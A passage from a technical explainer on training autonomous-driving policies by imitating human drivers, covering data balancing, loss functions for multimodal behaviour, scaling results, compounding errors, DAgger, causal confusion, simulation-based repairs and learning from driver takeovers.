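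Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the other road users in Waymo's recordings and tested how well these models predicted the Waymo car's own driver. Ten observed miles helped as much as two to three demonstrated ones. That is a useful gain from data the company already has, but the observed vehicles were all close to a Waymo car, and recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

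The method suits planners that work from a map and a list of objects, because images from the neighbours' cameras aren't available. The neighbours are also strangers, and Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some may drive unsafely, but leave filtering them out to future work. Favouring large changes of heading could make this worse, because swerving changes a car's heading just as turning does.

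### Filtering and balancing

A model trained on unfiltered driving will mainly learn to go straight. Pomerleau had this problem with a network that trained on a rolling set of 200 images. A long straight road would soon have filled the set, and the network would have lost its ability to take bends. So whenever 15 new images arrived, he replaced the ten images the network handled best and five chosen at random. The random replacements gradually removed examples in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way, which would otherwise have stayed in the set because the network would never have handled them well.

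Bojarski and colleagues kept only the recordings in which the driver stayed in a lane. They used ten images per second because a higher rate would have added nearly identical images. They also raised the share of images showing curves.

The recordings are now much larger, but they still consist mostly of lane keeping. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's driving data from over ten countries. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of it, turns 5.2 percent and lane changes 3 percent. They kept the mix of roads, weather and light close to real driving to measure the value of ordinary data. They took the training and test recordings from separate areas so that a model couldn't do well just by recognising a junction.

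Baniodeh and colleagues took 30-second pieces from nearly 6 million drives, then filtered them and removed duplicates. This left 5.6 million miles and roughly 450,000 hours of driving. The average speed is only about 12 miles per hour, so the set must contain a lot of slow traffic and waiting. They cut it into 541 million training examples, each with five seconds of history and eleven seconds of future. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples overlap heavily and the set is less varied than the same number of non-overlapping examples would be.

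There is good evidence that balancing the training data helps. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenes improved a model more than adding random ones. Sonmez and colleagues describe a planner that performed as well when trained on a tenth of its dataset as on all of it, and collided less. A separate model selected that tenth by predicting which scenes would be difficult.

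Balancing the training data can also go too far. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car in one of every ten training scenes, the model will learn to expect this far too often and may brake unnecessarily. Engineers should therefore test it on the natural mix of scenes as well as on the rare ones.

### The behaviour cloning loss

Once the examples are ready, training is ordinary supervised learning. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, usually measures the difference between plan and recording by squared distance:

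loss(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ ‖yᵢₜ − π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ)ₜ‖²

π_θ is the policy, a network with parameters θ. For each example i of N, oᵢ is what the car sensed and cᵢ is the navigation command. At each time point *t* of T, yᵢₜ is the human driver's position and π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ)ₜ is the policy's planned position. The double bars stand for the distance between the two positions.

The training software takes a small batch of examples, calculates the network's plans and measures the loss. It works out how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. In DAVE-2, T was 1 and the "position" was a steering value. Naumann and colleagues trained a model that plans 15 positions over three seconds.

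### When drivers disagree

Squared error works well if human drivers scatter more or less evenly around one best path. Often they don't. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half the drivers pass it 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. If the model plans to pass at position *x*, with the obstacle at zero, its average squared error is

½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

This loss is smallest at x = 0, where the path goes straight through the obstacle. Its loss is 4, compared with 8 for a path that copies either group of drivers exactly. More data of the same kind won't help, because the minimum is the same with a million examples as with two.

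Using the plain distance instead of its square doesn't solve the problem when drivers split evenly. The average distance is then 2 metres for every position between the two groups, so the loss is no higher for hitting the obstacle than for going around it. If 60 percent of drivers go left, plain distance favours the left-hand path, but squared error favours a path only 0.4 metres left of centre, which would still hit the obstacle.

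The same thing can happen with timing. If half the drivers wait behind a stopped van and half pull out immediately, the average path goes partway into the opposite lane. No driver did this, and it may be more dangerous than either waiting or pulling out.

A navigation command removes only the disagreement about the route. Naumann and colleagues' model predicts a single path, so they tell it about upcoming turns and lane changes to remove that disagreement.

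Pomerleau's network partly addressed the averaging failure. It had 30 output units, each for a different steering direction, and was trained to produce a hill of activity around the correct one. If drivers disagreed, there could be two hills. His software found the most active unit and averaged only over the hill around it, so it would have steered in one of the two directions instead of between them. DAVE-2 lost this ability because it output only one number, though this probably mattered little for a system that only followed lanes.

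### Outputs that keep the choices apart

A model that outputs a single path is fast and simple, and it needs no further step to choose a plan. That can be enough for lane keeping. For driving that involves a choice, engineers now mostly use models whose outputs can represent several possibilities.

The most direct way is to have the model predict several paths, each with a probability. For each training example, only the predicted path closest to the human's path is moved towards it, and the probability of that prediction is raised. At the obstacle, one path can settle 2 metres to the left and another 2 metres to the right, each with a probability of one half. The method can fail if one path starts out closest to nearly every example, because training then barely changes the others.

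Another approach treats driving like text. A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained choose small movements from a fixed list in the same way, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

p(a₁, …, a_T | S) = p(a₁ | S) · p(a₂ | a₁, S) · … · p(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁, S)

Here S is the scene and aₜ is the movement at step *t*. Their models do this for eight road users at once. The loss at each step is −log p of the movement that the human made. If the model gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, its average loss at that step is 0.69. If it gives "straight on" 98 percent and each side 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. Training therefore favours splitting the probability between the two sides over putting it on the middle. Each later movement depends on the earlier ones, so once the model has moved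 left, it continues round the left side.

Diffusion models start with a random path and remove the noise in steps. In training, software adds noise to human paths, and the network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. This uses squared error too, so it may seem surprising that it avoids the averaging failure. At the obstacle, if σ is the amount of noise and *x* is the noisy position, the best estimate of the original position is

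2·tanh(2x/σ²)

Suppose the noisy position is 1 metre to the right. When σ is 4 metres, the estimate is 0.25 metres, close to the middle, because the noisy position could easily have come from drivers who went either way. When σ is 1 metre, the estimate is 1.93 metres, almost exactly where the right-hand drivers went. So the path moves towards one side as the noise falls. The drawback is that the network usually has to run several times for each plan. Guan and colleagues list VADv2 and DiffusionDrive among the planners that output a distribution over several trajectories.

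With any of these outputs, the system still has to choose one path for the car to follow. PLUTO combines the model's confidence in each path with a rule-based check of safety and comfort. In simulated driving tests, Baniodeh and colleagues generated 128 paths and picked one that lay close to the others on average, with an adjustment for progress. This picks a typical path from those the model proposed, so it doesn't average a left path with a right one. But a high probability only means that human drivers often do something, not that it is safe.

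### What more data buys

Companies collect so much driving because they expect more data to produce better models. Baniodeh and colleagues tested this with 84 models of different sizes, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. They measured how badly each one predicted the movements of drivers and other road users, and found that the loss of the best models followed

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

C is the total amount of computation used in training, and a, b and L∞ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows, but each further improvement takes more computation. L∞ is the level the loss would never fall below. The researchers couldn't tell whether it reflects real unpredictability in how people drive or just the limits of the dataset and its overlapping examples.

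As computation (C) increased, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and uses about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was around 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving models need far more data for their size. One likely reason is that so much of the data shows cars going straight.

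Models that predicted better also drove better in simulation. They drove 30-second scenes in which some of the other road users replayed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenes fell along a similar curve as the computation grew. Because these models differed mainly in scale, they give better evidence for a link between open-loop and closed-loop results than comparisons of unrelated published methods do.

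Waymo's own summary, *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025), presents the closed-loop trend as a main finding, but the technical report warns that the range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. The report also counts a scene as failed if the car collides or makes much more or much less progress than the human did. Like displacement error, this measure can therefore penalise a safe pass where the human waited.

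NVIDIA's results are less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues trained the same camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the model's three-second plan from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. They estimated that reducing the error by another 5 percent would take 273,000 more hours. That estimate applies to a small network, but a larger one matched the small network's best result with about 3,000 hours.

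In simulation, their models stopped improving after 256 hours of data. With more data, they still drove only about a kilometre on average before leaving the road, even on motorways with little traffic. A larger planning component didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to compensate for differences between real and simulated scenes. The researchers partly blame the errors that build up when a model trained to copy human driving drives by itself.

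The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one found a plateau. Waymo's models received a ready-made description of the scene and chose among many paths, while NVIDIA's took camera images as input and predicted a single path. But a company can't assume that training on more hours of ordinary driving will make its cars drive better.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, nevertheless set a target in miles in January 2026, when he said that safe driving without supervision would need "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla announces crazy new Full Self-Driving milestone*. He argued, correctly, that driving involves a very large number of rare, complex situations, but total mileage doesn't show how many of them Tesla has found and used. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) points out that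 Waymo has a better safety record with a fraction of the data. Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps and drives in a limited area, so this doesn't prove that its data are better, but it does show that mileage is a poor measure of safety.

### The limits of a perfect copy

Even a model that did exactly what its demonstrators would have done in every situation would drive only as well as they do. In *DriveZero* (2026), recorded human driving scores 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's rule-based measure, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning scores 95.8. The difference is small, and the policy was given the exact position of everything around it, which no real car has. Still, by this measure, it is possible to drive better than the people in the recordings.

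A model trained to copy human drivers would also copy their bad habits. If a driver does 35 in a 30 zone, the training data includes 35 as an example to copy. Engineers can filter out speeding and rolling stops, but following too closely and cutting corners are harder to define.

Good drivers mostly avoid emergencies, so the more carefully a company chooses its demonstrators, the fewer recordings it will have of a skidding car or a last-second swerve. Less careful drivers would provide more of these recordings, but also more examples of the behaviour that causes emergencies.

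Demonstrations contain no examples marked as wrong. A model that learns from them which paths are likely will therefore give a low probability to anything its drivers rarely did, whether dangerous or merely unusual. For example, passing a van slowly with plenty of room might be as rare in the data as forcing an oncoming car to brake.

The recordings also don't contain the driver's reasons. Once someone starts braking for a pedestrian, the car usually keeps slowing down, so a model can predict the braking from the car's own recent motion without learning anything about pedestrians. Naumann and colleagues withhold that motion history from their model to prevent this, and PLUTO does the same. This removes one shortcut, but the driver's reason is still missing. Someone may wait behind a van because a car is coming or because the van hides the road ahead. The recordings can look the same in either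 case, and a model that learns the wrong reason may pull out as soon as the oncoming car has passed, while the road ahead is still hidden.

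## Why copied driving fails on the road and how it is repaired

Policies trained to copy human drivers fail on the road for two main reasons. Their small errors build up as they drive, and they may have learned to respond to something that accompanied the drivers' actions but did not cause them.

### How errors build up

If the policy lets the car drift 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it has few training examples of steering back from there, because careful drivers seldom drift like this. This mismatch between the training data and the situations the car meets is called covariate shift. It probably makes the next plan a little worse, so the car drifts further.

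Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state an upper limit on the damage, which comes from earlier work by two of them. A drive consists of T decisions. In the situations the demonstrator meets, the policy chooses differently from the demonstrator with an average probability of ε. Suppose that each wrong decision costs 1 and each right one costs nothing. The limit then follows in three steps:

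1. Until its first wrong decision, the policy has taken the car exactly where the demonstrator would have, so ε applies. The chance of going wrong at some point in the drive is at most ε added up T times, or εT.
2. After that, the car may be somewhere the demonstrator never goes. ε gives no information about such places, so in the worst case every remaining decision is wrong, and there are at most T of them.
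3. The average number of wrong decisions is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has 600 decisions. If a policy agrees with human drivers on 99.9 percent of decisions in recordings, ε is 0.001 and the limit is 0.001 × 600², or 360 wrong decisions. Under this limit, the policy could still be wrong for more than half of the minute.

The limit is loose because it counts 600 wrong decisions for a mistake, even one made in the last second. A policy that goes wrong at random once in a thousand decisions and then never recovers would make about 149 wrong decisions in one minute, on average. Over two minutes the limit is 1,440, which is more than the 1,200 decisions the car makes. But in some problems, the number of wrong decisions a copied policy makes does grow with T².

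### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A demonstrator drives, and engineers train a policy on the recordings. The policy then drives, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the old ones, train a new policy on all of them, and repeat the process with the new policy driving.

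A series of imagined drives shows why this helps. In the first, the demonstrator makes all T decisions. In each later drive, the policy makes one more decision before the demonstrator takes over, until the policy makes all T. Each added decision matters only if the policy gets it wrong, which happens with average probability ε, now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. If one wrong decision can add at most *u* to the penalty when the demonstrator drives from then on, the total extra penalty is at most uTε. When the penalty is the number of wrong decisions, *u* is 1, and the limit for the one-minute drive is 0.6 instead of 360.

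That comparison is a little unfair to plain copying, because it assumes the same ε in both cases. It is harder to be right 99.9 percent of the time in the varied situations that a flawed policy gets into than on a demonstrator's tidy drives. The guarantee also has several conditions:

- Some policy of the chosen type must be able to match the demonstrator across all the situations collected.
- The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point and no flat stretches (strong convexity), which deep networks generally don't have.
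- The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, which could mean hundreds of rounds for a one-minute drive.
- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong decision puts the car in front of a lorry, even a perfect driver may not be able to save it. In that case *u* can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart falls off after a large error. A policy trained only on the person's own laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen.

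DAgger was also tested on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copied policy often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do from so close. A car that stops too close behind a van could have the same problem. DAgger's policy eventually learned to get free, because it had been stuck often enough for the demonstrator to label those moments.

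DAgger is hard to use on a real road. A half-trained policy has to drive the car, sometimes into dangerous situations, while a person indicates several times a second what they would do. The person's inputs don't affect the car, and people steer by watching how the car responds, so these labels are probably worse than real driving. Later versions let the person take control of the car instead.

### When plain copying is enough

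NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steered a car for most of a trip by doing little more than copying human steering, so errors don't always build up as badly as the limit allows. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. With enough data, ε falls to zero, so no errors build up. In the hard regime, the network can't copy the demonstrator exactly, and its errors lead to situations the demonstrator never visits. Growth with T² is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the demonstrator provides more help.

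Between them is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The network still can't copy exactly, but the demonstrator visits every situation at least occasionally. If no situation is more than *C* times as common for the policy as for the demonstrator, the cost of plain copying is at most *CuTε*. With a *C* of 10 and a *u* of 1, that is at most 6 wrong decisions in the one-minute drive. How close a policy comes to the figure of 360 therefore depends on whether the recordings show how to recover.

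Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime. For these problems, they propose running the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to recorded examples that resemble those situations. This requires no new demonstrations. They support the method with proofs but not experimental results, because plain copying already came close to the demonstrator on nearly all the standard control tasks they tried, which they conclude are too easy.

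Driving probably includes all three regimes. Recordings contain many small corrections, because people constantly wander slightly within their lane, but almost no recoveries from a car heading for the kerb at a sharp angle. Even the small corrections may not be enough, since the models that Naumann and colleagues trained kept leaving the road in simulation no matter how much human driving they were trained on.

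### Learning the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that films the dashboard as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict braking almost perfectly from this light, so it may never learn to look for pedestrians. When the model drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake until the light comes on.

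They tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. Some policies saw the normal game screen, and others saw the same screen with a symbol showing the previous action. The symbol gave accurate extra information, but the policies that had it needed many more demonstrations to play equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the symbol predicted the demonstrator's moves better on recordings they hadn't trained on, but scored worse when they played.

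For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce other researchers' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received overhead images of the scene, and an otherwise identical one also received the car's own recent path. The second network predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove only a little over half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied so much that they would mean little alone, but the second network also did worse on the other two measures.

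One response is to withhold the car's past motion, as Naumann and colleagues do. De Haan and colleagues tried to find the misleading inputs automatically. They trained one network to act with any combination of its inputs switched off, tested different combinations, and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of trial runs. They didn't test it on driving, where the trial runs would include many crashes and have to take place in a simulator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, so its method can learn from recordings alone, without trial runs.

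Spencer and colleagues dispute that this is a causal problem. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe everything that determined the demonstrator's action, so plain copying would have learned the right rule from unlimited data that covered every situation. On this view, the policy relies on a cue that is nearly always right in the recordings, and its few errors then feed back into that cue. When Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with better optimisation and different networks, plain copying performed reasonably well.

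They accept that the causal explanation would be right if something the policy can't observe had influenced the demonstrator. This surely happens on real roads. A driver may wait because of a pedestrian the cameras can't see, or because another driver waved. More data of the same kind won't help there, although it might help with the dashboard light. For ordinary braking and steering, both explanations lead to much the same advice, which is to test the policy while it drives and to be suspicious of a low error on recordings.

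### Cars that stop and never restart

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and records ten images a second. In 299 of the 300 images the right action is to stay still, and in one it is to go. A model that stays still whenever the car's speed is zero is right on 99.7 percent of these images, but once the car stops, it will never start again.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem and measured it in the CARLA simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so bad human habits can't explain the failures. They trained policies on 10 or 100 hours of its driving in one town, then tested them in that town and in a second one. These are the results on streets without traffic:

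| Test conditions | Routes completed, 10 hours | Routes completed, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town, same weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Same town, new weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town, same weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Training on ten times as much data made the policy much worse in the new town with new weather, and almost all the extra failures were cars that ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues also found that, with more data, runs more often failed because the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They attribute this to the extra hours of data containing mostly the same few behaviours, which strengthened the false link between standing still and staying still.

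More data doesn't always make this problem worse. In the table, fewer cars ran out of time with more data when the town was new but the weather was familiar. Chance in training also matters a great deal. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and one hit other cars more often while the other kept stopping for no reason. The jump from 4 to 42 percent could therefore be partly due to an unlucky training run.

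One repair was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image while it learned to drive. This prediction requires the network to use visual signs such as a clear road or a green light, so it depends less on the measured speed. In a new town with new weather, the change raised the share of completed routes from 66 to 90 percent without traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Even in the training town, the policy completed only 42 percent of routes in dense traffic, and most failures were collisions.

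A car that is quicker to accelerate gets stuck less but crashes more, so fixing one of these failures can easily make the other worse. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore measured both in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. They compressed each view of the scene into 128 variables and kept only those whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. A small network then set the speed from the two variables that remained. They report over 75 percent less inertia (getting stuck) and over 30 percent fewer collisions than earlier methods in CARLA.

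That is a large improvement, but the selection test still measures prediction, so it identifies true causes only if the variables include every relevant cause. Two variables may be enough to follow traffic in a simulator where the demonstrator obeys simple rules, but probably not on a real street.

### Artificial disturbances and penalties

Engineers can add drift to the training data instead of waiting for the policy to drift. Codevilla and colleagues used a program as the driver and randomly pushed its steering for half a second to two seconds at a time. They trained the policy on the program's corrections, not on the pushes. Doing this to a human driver in traffic would be dangerous.

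In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) altered the recordings instead. Working at Waymo, they had 30 million examples of human driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but plain copying was still not enough. On a narrow street with a parked car, for example, the policy trained this way got stuck or hit the car when it could have edged past.

ChauffeurNet receives a picture of the scene from above instead of camera images. Other software makes this picture from the sensor data, drawing in the road, the route and the traffic lights and showing other road users as boxes. This makes it easy to redraw the scene as if the car had been somewhere else. Bansal and colleagues took a recorded trajectory, kept its start and end, and moved the middle point by up to half a metre forwards or backwards and to either side. They also turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that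 point. They then fitted a smooth path through the three points and discarded paths that were too sharply curved to drive. The second half of each new path shows the policy how to return to the recorded trajectory.

Some of the altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose, because the human recordings contained no collisions to learn from. Copying them would teach the policy to crash, so they added penalties for bad outcomes to the copying loss. The collision penalty is

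(1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

The picture is W pixels wide and H pixels high. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given pixel, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. A plan that is certain to overlap a parked car therefore gets twice the penalty of one with a 50 percent chance of the same overlap. Altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

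A policy can learn to use the car's past motion as a shortcut, stopping at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues also removed the past positions from half of the training examples, so the policy had to use other inputs to decide when to stop. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar method on their own tasks. It helped in only one of three Atari games. It helped in both control tasks, but less than their own method did.

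The finished model handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights when driving a real car. Its training needed no simulator, but in the altered examples other road users still move exactly as recorded. That is realistic if the car is half a metre out of place, but not if it pulls out in front of somebody. Bansal and colleagues suggest that merging and similar manoeuvres may need reinforcement learning with simulated traffic.

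Engineers also have to guess which disturbances to add. They chose the limits of half a metre and 60 degrees in advance, whereas DAgger collects the errors that a policy actually makes. Adding sideways shifts, for instance, does little to help a policy that tends to brake too late.

### Adding reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own mistakes in a simulator, and nobody has to label them. A simple way to combine this with imitation is to maximise

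(average total reward) + λ · (average log-probability of the human's action)

The second part is the usual copying objective, and λ sets its weight. If λ is very large, the policy only copies. If λ is zero, the policy may learn to drive in a way that earns reward but no person would recognise as normal. The copying part therefore also limits the harm from a flawed reward formula.

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) tested imitation combined with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards and more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. It grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest scenes by over 38 percent.

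The combined method does substantially better in the hardest scenes, which matter most, but it would still fail in about 60 of them for every 100 where plain copying failed. The benefit was greatest where demonstrations were scarce, which also supports the idea that recordings contain too few recoveries and near misses.

The policy learns whatever works in the simulator, so this method depends much more on the simulator than ChauffeurNet's disturbances do. The simplest simulator replays the recorded traffic. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind still follows its recorded path and hits the policy's car. A policy penalized for such collisions may learn not to brake.

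### Training in learned and reconstructed worlds

Engineers can replace the replay with a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. In principle, simulated drivers can then respond to the policy. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do.

Schofield and colleagues used TrafficBots V1.5, a model that normally moves every vehicle in a scene, including the self-driving car. They made the self-driving car repeat its real, recorded drive instead, while the model moved the other vehicles. In one scene, the self-driving car stops when the light turns yellow, and the simulated car behind drives into it. When the model controlled both cars, it sent both through the junction, so the one behind never needed to stop. They point out that a policy trained in this simulation would have an incentive not to stop at junctions.

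They scored 4,393 scenes for realism with and without this change. By their stricter definition, which required a larger drop in the score, the simulated traffic became less realistic in about a quarter of the scenes. The vehicles that directly affected the self-driving car's behaviour were the most sensitive to the change, and these matter most for training a policy. A model with a good overall realism score can therefore still be unsuitable for training a policy. Schofield and colleagues suggest making randomly chosen vehicles follow their recorded paths while the model trains, so that it learns to handle traffic it doesn't control.

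A world model can also help a policy recover from drift by using predicted numbers instead of explicit traffic scenes. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at NVIDIA that represents each moment as 512 numbers. During training, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next 512 numbers. Training compares these with the numbers computed from the recording and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. It can also trace a difference back through several predictions and correct the earlier action that caused it. The policy sometimes continues from a predicted moment instead of a recorded one, so it practices in situations the demonstrator never reached. The car doesn't need the world model after training.

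In CARLA, their policy had a driving score of 70 out of 100 using one camera, in a town and weather it hadn't trained on. MILE, an earlier world-model method, scored 61 after training on nearly five times as many episodes. The network by Codevilla and colleagues, from five years earlier, scored 8 in the same comparison. The demonstrator, a program that knew the exact state of the simulation, scored 88.

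Popov and colleagues also trained a version without the world model. It drove worse, but they say it still drove well, mainly because its image-processing network had already learned from a large collection of other pictures. Some of the progress since 2019 therefore comes from better vision, not better recovery. The training episodes lasted only 1.2 seconds, which is long enough to learn to steer back to the middle of a lane but too short to learn that a car waiting behind a van makes no progress.

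Their method relies on the world model's predictions staying accurate in situations that no recording contains. It also treats the demonstrator's state as the target, which makes sense after a small drift. But if the policy has already started to pass the van while the demonstrator waited, returning to the demonstrator's position may be its most dangerous option.

Other simulators reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and generate the images that the car's cameras would have taken from a different position. The policy can then train on realistic images of the situations its own errors lead to. These images are most reliable near the recording car's path, so they suit small drifts better than a long detour into the opposite lane. The reconstruction also doesn't determine how other drivers would react, so engineers still have to replay those drivers' recorded movements, write rules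 for them or use a learned traffic model.

The failed turns in Gao and colleagues' tests show that none of these repairs has removed the original problem from recent models. Their results also suggest that a policy can learn the quirks of one simulator. If simulated drivers always slow down for a car that pulls out around a van, the policy will learn to pull out, and it will still score well when tested in the same simulator.

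## Learning from drivers who take over

DAgger needs a person to label the situations a policy reaches. Takeovers provide similar information on ordinary trips in supervised cars, but drivers take over for their own reasons. They may take over too late or when nothing was wrong, and sometimes they don't when they should.

### What a takeover log contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes logs from a supervised driving system in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When a driver or safety tester takes control, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. The recording contains the sensor data, the paths the software planned and what the person did next. After dropping recordings with missing data or broken paths, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers. Navigation problems, such as a missed right turn, made up 35.8 percent of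 the raw logs, lane changes 33.5 percent and obstacle avoidance 22.3 percent.

The recording of a takeover doesn't include the driver's reason, so engineers have to interpret it. If the driver braked as the car edged out past a van, engineers can train the software to copy the braking as one more demonstration, penalise the edging out, or infer a preference for braking over edging out from that position. Copying assumes only that the driver responded well. Penalties and preferences also assume that the software was driving badly, so the software can learn more from each takeover, but they do more damage if the driver was wrong.

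### Copying the correction

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) train the policy to copy the driver's corrections. They wanted to fix a practical problem with DAgger, which often has the person steer without full control of the car. In the version they tested, the car carried out either the person's action or the policy's, chosen at random at every time step. The person's action had an 85 percent chance of being used in the first round and only about 44 percent in the fifth. When half of the driver's inputs have no effect, the car feels slow to respond, and people tend to overcorrect.

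In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive and takes full control when the situation looks unsafe. They hand back control once the car is safe again. Only the person's driving goes into the training data, and retraining then works as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, so the policy had to weave between them. They trained a first policy on 10,000 examples of human driving, then added about 2,000 examples in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had the least control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag made the person's steering worse. By HG-DAgger's last round, the policy avoided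 trouble so well that the person supplied fewer than the planned 2,000 examples.

They also trained policies on a real car, using simulated obstacles and keeping a safety driver on board. The task is easy compared with city driving because the policy receives exact distances instead of camera images and the obstacles don't move. Still, giving the person full control is a sensible change that requires no new mathematics.

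HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to estimate where the finished policy is likely to drive badly. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks and measured how much their outputs disagreed, which they call doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values, which are the most relevant because they came from policies close to the finished one. A car could hand control to a more cautious program when doubt exceeds the threshold. If drivers react late, though, the doubt is recorded after the mistake, so the threshold may be wrong.

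### Penalising what the policy did

HG-DAgger throws away the policy's own driving. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use it as well. Their method, HACO, has no reward formula for good driving. It trains the policy to maximise

(value of its action) + (variety of its actions) − (expected cost of takeovers)

A second network learns the values from takeovers. Whenever a person takes control, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the policy would have taken. Training also passes value back to earlier actions, so an action that leads to a good situation gains value too. The variety term keeps the policy trying different actions where the person allows it.

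The method includes a takeover cost because the value network learns from drives that the person and the policy shared. If a person always rescues the car at the edge of the road, steering towards the edge is followed by good driving, so the value network can rate it highly. The policy may then learn to provoke takeovers, which would make it useless without a person to rescue it. Li and colleagues found evidence that the policy provoked takeovers when they removed the cost.

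The cost depends on how much the policy and the person disagree:

C = 1 − cos φ

Each action is an arrow, with steering along one axis and acceleration along the other, and φ is the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0. HACO applies this cost only at the first moment of a takeover.

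Li and colleagues also tried a fixed cost of 1 for every takeover, and it worked less well. People react a little late, so the policy may already be braking when the person takes over, and a fixed cost would then penalise the right action. Basing the cost on the angle between the policy's action and the person's mostly avoids this. But the angle doesn't measure how strong the actions are, so gentle braking has a cost of zero even when the person brakes as hard as possible. HACO has to learn the difference between gentle and hard braking through the value network.

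In its developers' tests, mostly in the driving simulator MetaDrive, HACO learned from much less data than standard imitation and reinforcement learning, and drove more safely. It did far worse in a later comparison that two of the same researchers ran.

### Extending a takeover into the future

When a driver takes over early, the car stays out of danger, so there is no recording of what to do in the dangerous position. The policy may still reach that position when it drives alone. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use predictions to make up for the missing recordings in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*.

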